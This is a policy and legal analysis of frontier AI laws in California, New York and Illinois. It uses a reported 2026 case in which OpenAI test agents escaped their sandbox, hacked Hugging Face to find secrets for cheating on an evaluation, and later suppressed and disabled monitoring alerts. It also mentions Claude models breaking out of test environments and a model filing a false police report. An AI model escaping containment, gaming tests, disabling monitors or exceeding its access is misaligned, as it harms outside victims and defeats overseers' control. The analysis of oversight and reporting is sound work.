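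The duty to follow one's own framework is perhaps the most unusual part of the law, because it lets the state enforce a company's safety policy. If a developer writes that it will never release a model before outside experts have tested it, releasing one without those tests can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Like the FTC's power over broken promises, this gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to address all ten topics, but they can do so vaguely. They can also change their frameworks and publish the new versions up to 30 days later. A breach is easiest to prove when the promise is specific, so the most careful developers may take on the most legal risk.

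Smaller frontier developers must provide the basic transparency report and both kinds of incident notice, and they may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section does not apply to them, so the Attorney General cannot recover an SB 53 penalty from a smaller developer that hides an incident. Few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much could.

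The Attorney General might also be able to sue such a company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and allows injunctions. SB 53 itself does not let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a model. Courts generally let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge violations of other statutes, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. This route is uncertain, however, because a developer could object that the Legislature chose a specific penalty and deliberately spared smaller companies.

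Outsiders will find it hard to notice missing reports. Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and covered employees' whistleblower reports are exempt from public records requests. The California Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is reasonable, and confidentiality may make companies more willing to report. But a journalist who learns of an incident cannot use a records request to find out whether the developer reported it.

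### Protection for employees who report

Employees are one of the few ways the state could learn of a hidden incident. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law. They are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. In both cases they need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

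These provisions apply to frontier developers of every size. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. If she was dismissed, for example, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing.

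Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says all frontier developers must provide this channel, but the statute requires it only of large ones.

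Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection and weakening safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirms that legislators removed contractors from the protections. The definition of a covered employee may also exclude the person who first sees an incident, such as an infrastructure engineer with no responsibility for safety. Companies could reduce the number of covered employees further by assigning safety work to a small team or to contractors.

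The law's supporters can point out that SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and in doing so expressly mentions violations of SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects ordinary employees who report violations of law, so the infrastructure engineer would have some protection if she told the authorities about an unreported critical safety incident. She would have less protection if she reported a serious danger that broke no rule, which is a real gap because the incident definition leaves out so many dangerous events. A contractor may have no protection under either law.

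Supporters have also defended the law's limited scope. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave more room for experimentation than rigid technical requirements would. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told a conference in February 2026 that it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also predicted that audits could return under the next governor. These are decent arguments for starting with a narrow law, but they don't justify giving a contractor who reports a danger less protection than an employee doing the same job.

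### The first year

California has built a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report incidents. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services links to it from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of risk from internal use of their models.

Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish, but confidentiality makes it hard to tell what they have sent through the portal. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report on incidents. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, notes that it will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved. The report will also cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a low number could mean that few incidents occurred or that developers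 reported few of them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, called the law a critical first step. The approach is to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues had already helped design this approach in the California report of 2025. Some of the guide's authors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so it is well informed but not detached.

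According to the Carnegie report, California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The report also identifies basic but important choices in implementing the law, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident information. Evaluation capacity and incident reporting directly affect enforcement, because California must largely trust a company's risk assessment if it has no evaluators, and may not know when to question that assessment if it receives no incident reports.

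The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI's agents made the problem with SB 53's definition of an incident more visible. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If she was right, the reporting duty may have covered little at first. In September, Newsom asked experts to recommend adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

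California does not appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53 by December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, and his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Attorney General's office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When he sued OpenAI in November, he relied on public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up its profits from them, and mentions no SB 53 penalty.

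## The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal prototype it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of these agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

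The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, the Associated Press reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little when the developer learns of an incident only from the victim.

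Nobody seriously disputes the basic facts of the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and what it had told the public about its safeguards.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Two of the four parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident require a death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the agents physically hurt anyone. Those two parts therefore do not appear to cover the breach, even though OpenAI clearly lost control of the agents, and even if the agents reached model weights stored at Hugging Face.

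Another part of the law covers harm that results from a catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either would satisfy the law's test for the model's behavior. But nothing suggests that the damage came close to the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so this part would apply only if a court accepted the weaker reading of the statute, under which smaller harm can count.

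The remaining part, deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably would not apply. But a model can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone. The state would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, for example by hiding their activity from its monitors, and that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

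A later episode may fit this part better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The agents were in actual use, so OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for evaluations. It could still argue that the agents switched off a control without deceiving anyone, or that the added risk was small.

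The state said the July breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If it had, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering its agents' role, until August 4, to report it.

Pho reports that Senator Wiener thinks it was a mistake to leave such a hack out, and that Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 1047 would have covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach increased that risk, so SB 1047 might not have settled the matter either.

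OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law. In a statement of August 22, it proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would address OpenAI's failure to notice the attack, but would not by itself give the state any information. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes the statement as a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name.

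OpenAI may have told the state about the breach even though the law did not require it. Outsiders cannot easily check, because incident reports are confidential. Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. That could mean OpenAI called him, or that his staff read the announcement on July 21. OpenAI later told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but by then the company was under investigation.

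### The investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on September 30. He could serve it because California law lets the heads of state departments demand documents and testimony in investigations within their authority, and ask a court to enforce the demand.

Enforcement takes time if the company resists. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. No court has decided who is right, but almost four months after OpenAI discovered the breach, the state was still asking for details of the other incidents.

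Attorneys general from 15 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could legally refuse the last demand, because a letter is not a court order. The demand to preserve records has more force, because a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit risks penalties in court.

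On September 24, Bonta and 24 other attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing and for government investigators with direct access to companies' books and records after an incident (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). That access would go well beyond the short incident reports SB 53 requires.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

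Bonta had some leverage over OpenAI before the breach. California's attorney general supervises charities, and OpenAI began as one, so Bonta reviewed its 2025 restructuring. Shopifreaks reports that before he cleared it, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

This was an unusual way to get a safety commitment from an AI developer, and it depended on the company's history as a charity. A competitor that began as an ordinary business would have had no reason to sign. The commitment to have a committee review each model is also easier to keep than one to contain each test. If the committee reviewed a model and judged the risk acceptable, the company might have kept the agreement even though the model later escaped.

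In May 2026, before any of this happened, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition was mainly concerned that the deal did not protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission and charitable assets. Bonta later sued under laws that apply to any business in the state.

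### The lawsuit's two claims

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, its business arm OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, but this was the first state suit specifically about the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

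He mainly alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also cites attacks on other targets, including OpenAI's own infrastructure and foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

Bonta's announcement refers to more than 80 "cyber incidents", while his complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Some may have involved no outside victim.

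**Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three.

- A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on its statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests. This is probably his strongest argument if he can point to specific promises, because a court can compare them with what happened. Vague assurances about taking safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.
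- A practice is *unlawful* if it violates some other law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organizations' systems without authorization. Computer crime laws generally require a person to act knowingly, however, and OpenAI can reply that none of its employees knew what the agents were doing.
- Courts have used several tests for an *unfair* practice. One of them weighs the harm against the benefits of the conduct, which would let OpenAI argue that testing dangerous capabilities before release protects the public.

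To prove **public nuisance**, the state must show that OpenAI created, or helped create, a condition that interferes with health, safety or the use of property and affects a community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and OpenAI's conduct must have been a substantial cause. The known victims are a limited number of organizations, so the state relies heavily on possible future harm. Bonta said at a press conference that without proper safeguards the models endanger "anything connected to the internet" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

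Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as pollution and blocked roads. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought judges should not use nuisance law to regulate lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive, and held former lead paint manufacturers liable for promoting paint they knew was hazardous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger, but lead paint was already in people's homes, while most of the harm he fears from OpenAI has not happened.

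The suit makes no separate claim under SB 53. Its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and Bonta's announcement does not mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the argument that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but to show that this breached SB 53, he would have to show that the policies were part of the company's published safety framework. That framework deals with catastrophic risks and may barely cover an ordinary intrusion.

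### Penalties and court orders

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. As with SB 53, the total depends on what counts as one violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control OpenAI has admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
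| Each person who saw a misleading statement (assuming 1 million) | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The statute lets courts decide how to count violations, and they look for a method that suits the facts. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting individual marketing communications as violations. Bonta's claim about misleading statements could therefore be worth far more than his claim about the hacking, but he would first need evidence of how many people the statements reached. Judges also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, so the largest figure in the table is not a realistic forecast.

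Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). Any profit from a failed test of an unreleased model would be hard to measure. The state could argue that careless testing helped OpenAI bring products to market sooner, but it would then have to estimate how much of the revenue came from that head start.

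The injunction matters more for safety than the money does. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. A judge could order OpenAI to contain and monitor its tests, and perhaps to report every loss of control to the state. A reporting order would create a duty that no statute imposes on OpenAI. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum penalty for failing to report an incident for 90 days would be only $540,000, but OpenAI would also risk punishment for contempt.

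### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that, since the breach, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

He has a point about the rest of the industry. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken out of test environments and got into three outside organizations, as Engadget notes. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has so far sued only OpenAI.

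This is unlikely to get the case dismissed, because a company generally cannot defend itself by showing that others broke the same law. It might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if every laboratory knew that agents could escape, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack. The changes made since July may be a better defense against an injunction, which is supposed to prevent future harm. Bonta answers that OpenAI and others have found similar attacks since then.

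### What a lawsuit can do that a reporting duty cannot

SB 53's duty to report incidents covers only listed events. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limit, so Bonta could sue under it over conduct that legislators had not anticipated. He can challenge both the testing itself and what OpenAI disclosed about it.

But he could sue only because Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it, and OpenAI then admitted its role. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, there might have been no investigation and no subpoena. A reporting duty is supposed to give the state this information even when the victim doesn't notice the attack. If SB 53 had covered losses of control that injure no one, OpenAI would have had to report any of the 80 or so incidents that happened after the law took effect, each within 15 days of discovering it. The reports would have been brief,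 but they would have given the state a list of the incidents.

A missing report is also much easier to prove. The state would need to show that a reportable incident occurred, that the developer discovered it, and that the deadline passed without a report. In the present case, it has to prove what OpenAI told the public, what the company knew about its test environment, and that the danger to the public outweighed the value of the tests, and each of these points could take months of expert testimony.

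This kind of lawsuit can take years. California also relied on the Unfair Competition Law when it sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and the parties announced a proposed settlement eight days later. The lead paint case took 19 years, from 2000 to a $305 million settlement in 2019. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in even the shorter of those periods. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction to restrict testing in the meantime, but he would have to persuade a judge before all the evidence had been presented.

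The Meta settlement also shows why a state might accept the delay. If the court approves it, Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years and change how its products work for teenagers. According to the California Attorney General, an independent auditor will have broad access to the company and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Legislators removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53, but Bonta could still obtain audits of OpenAI through a settlement or an injunction.

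The OpenAI case had barely begun by December 2026. No court had ruled on either claim by mid-November, IBTimes UK reported. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before December 16.

Even if Bonta wins, the injunction will bind OpenAI but not its competitors. Four advocacy groups have filed a broader private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law and, unlike the Attorney General, must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

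## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, one year after California's SB 53. Both borrow heavily from SB 53 and apply to the same large companies. New York adds a permanent office where those companies must register. Illinois copies the registration requirement and adds a yearly audit by an outside party.

### How New York's law changed

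The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and said legislators had agreed to change it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the changes on March 27, 2026. The changes replaced the Act's main provisions, so descriptions from 2025 are often out of date.

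The new text is weaker than the original. The original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The new maximums are $1 million and $3 million. The original also covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. New York now uses California's revenue test instead, which exempts well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

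The change to the definition of an incident may matter most. The original text included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 would have. The new text uses SB 53's narrower definition. If the original had been in force in July 2026, New York could have argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

### Registration with a permanent office

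The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A chatbot available to New Yorkers would probably be covered wherever its developer is based. The Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and Empire AI, a research consortium.

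A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. It files the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, including the company's names, its offices in the state and three contact people. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has owned that much in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

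DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which would let a journalist or competitor notice a missing name. California has no such list. Developers still decide for themselves whether they are covered, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue is hard to overlook. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to register. A foreign developer must name contacts, but they need not be in the United States or accept court papers on its behalf, so they are not full domestic representatives.

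Registered developers also share the cost of administering the Act, which makes DIGIT less likely to run short of money.

If a developer fails to register, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. The example developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, takes in that much in less than a second. The ban on operating without a statement could be a much stronger threat. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business, and the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies. She could therefore ask a court to bar an unregistered developer from operating in the state, although no court has yet considered this use of the Act. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

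New York is still building the offices that will enforce the law. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the Act. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that she was still recruiting lawyers for the unit.

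### New York's reports, rules and penalties

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. A developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish. As in California, it must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent danger. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing DIGIT's website, reports that this alert does not replace the report to the state. SB 53 is unclear on this point.

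Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The department's guidance makes these due 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. If New York lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, they must still send DIGIT copies of their federal incident reports, which also leaves New York with more control than California.

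DIGIT can also write rules to implement the Act. It can "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as more information after an incident. It might use this power to require reports on every loss of control, including those that injure nobody. A developer would object, on strong grounds, that legislators had abandoned a broader definition of an incident and that an office cannot restore it by rule. A rule requiring more detail about incidents that are already reportable would be much safer from legal challenge.

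The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers and cover the same four kinds of violation. The Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law partly makes up for this by protecting employees and many individual contractors who report violations of law or specific dangers to public health or safety.

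### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Incident reporting and annual registration begin in January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and obtain an audit begin a year later.

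The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could arrive well after January 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether those tests were good enough or whether the model is safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move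 from transparency to verification, which is fair if "verification" means checking the company against its own promises.

The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover it. This omission is surprising because a state is least able to find hidden incidents by itself. An auditor may still come across one, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If the developer also promises in the framework to report incidents to the state, failing to report one breaches the framework too.

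Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But Illinois does not license auditors or require developers to change auditors periodically, so a developer unhappy with a critical report can hire someone else the next year.

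Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act does not expressly let them test models or interview staff, although they could argue that some model access is necessary. To protect secrets, the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's signed report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer can redact it on much the same grounds as SB 53 allows. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from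 public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get one from an unwilling developer.

A developer that does not get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The Act has no separate penalty for obstructing the auditor. If a developer hired an auditor and then withheld key documents, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires. The developer would reply that an audit took place and produced a report. Lying to the auditor is riskier because the ban on misleading statements about compliance with the framework also covers private ones.

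### The example developer in both states

| Violation by the example developer | Maximum in New York | Maximum in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Operating for 90 days without registering | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Hiding an incident, as a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hiding another incident | $3 million | $3 million |
| Having no audit, as a first violation | No audit duty | $1 million |
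| Having no audit again the next year | No audit duty | $3 million |

Suppose the example developer again gains $10 million by hiding an incident and faces a 20 percent chance of detection. If all three states found out together and each treated the incident as one first violation, the combined maximum penalty would be $3 million, and the expected penalty would be at most $600,000. If the developer had violated each law before, the maximum would be $7 million, so it would still gain more by hiding the incident even if detection were certain.

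An audit makes detection more likely, but that doesn't help much when the penalty is so low. If auditors raised the chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, the expected penalty in Illinois for a first hidden incident would rise from $200,000 to only $600,000.

Illinois would notice a missing audit report much more easily than a hidden incident. But a developer that refused every audit for five years would owe at most $13 million, or $2.6 million a year. That is 0.0065 percent of the example developer's revenue, and a company with something serious to hide might pay it. Refusing would be conspicuous, though, and customers or investors might punish the company more severely than the state could.

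### Do three laws make a patchwork?

Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Companies that operate nationally can reasonably complain that each new law brings its own definitions, deadlines, forms and legal work. President Trump made a similar argument in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which called for one national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones".

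Supporters reply that legislators built the three laws on one another. Governor Kathy Hochul called New York's law part of "a unified benchmark" with California's (Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have effectively created a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer can hardly avoid them.

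The incident rules are a good test of these arguments because a developer has little time in an emergency to work out how the rules differ.

| Rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | If it results in death or injury | Same | Same |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Covered | Same | Same |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death or injury | Same | Same |
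| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | If this shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside tests designed to elicit it | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
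| Notice of imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same |

If a developer learned enough to suspect a reportable incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 9 a.m. that Thursday. California would give it until at least March 16. All three states ask for essentially the same short description, so the developer could write one report by Thursday and send it to all three, which would in effect make the shortest deadline apply nationwide.

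The longer documents overlap nearly as much. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The differences are small. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, and Illinois requires some summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer can meet these requirements by following the strictest version. The New York and Illinois laws also share what looks like a drafting error, since both penalize operating a "large frontier model" without registering but never define that term.

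For now, the patchwork argument is weak for the three laws' core duties. Developers do have to deal with separate portals, fees and renewal dates, and the Illinois audit adds a real cost. But the audit may also make the other two laws easier to enforce. If a published report shows that a developer broke the framework it uses in all three states, the attorneys general of California and New York can use that finding in their own cases.

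Uniformity also has a drawback for safety. Because New York and Illinois adopted California's definition, all three laws probably won't cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face. If only one state closes this gap, the laws will become less uniform.

The three states' laws could also diverge without new legislation. DIGIT may add reporting requirements through its rules, and courts in each state may interpret the same wording differently. If a New York court adopted the broader reading of harm from a catastrophic risk, developers would have to report smaller attacks there within 72 hours, even if California's courts disagreed.

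## California's 2026 auditor laws and proposals for a stronger statute

In 2024, a year before SB 53, California legislators passed a much stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how the law could require several of the things in SB 1047. Their November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends binding safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation and a power to shut down models in an emergency. California has so far enacted only a small part of what the report recommends, in two laws about AI auditors.

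### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully, including every copy under their control. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have let the Attorney General see the auditor's unredacted report on request, which Illinois's audit law does not clearly allow.

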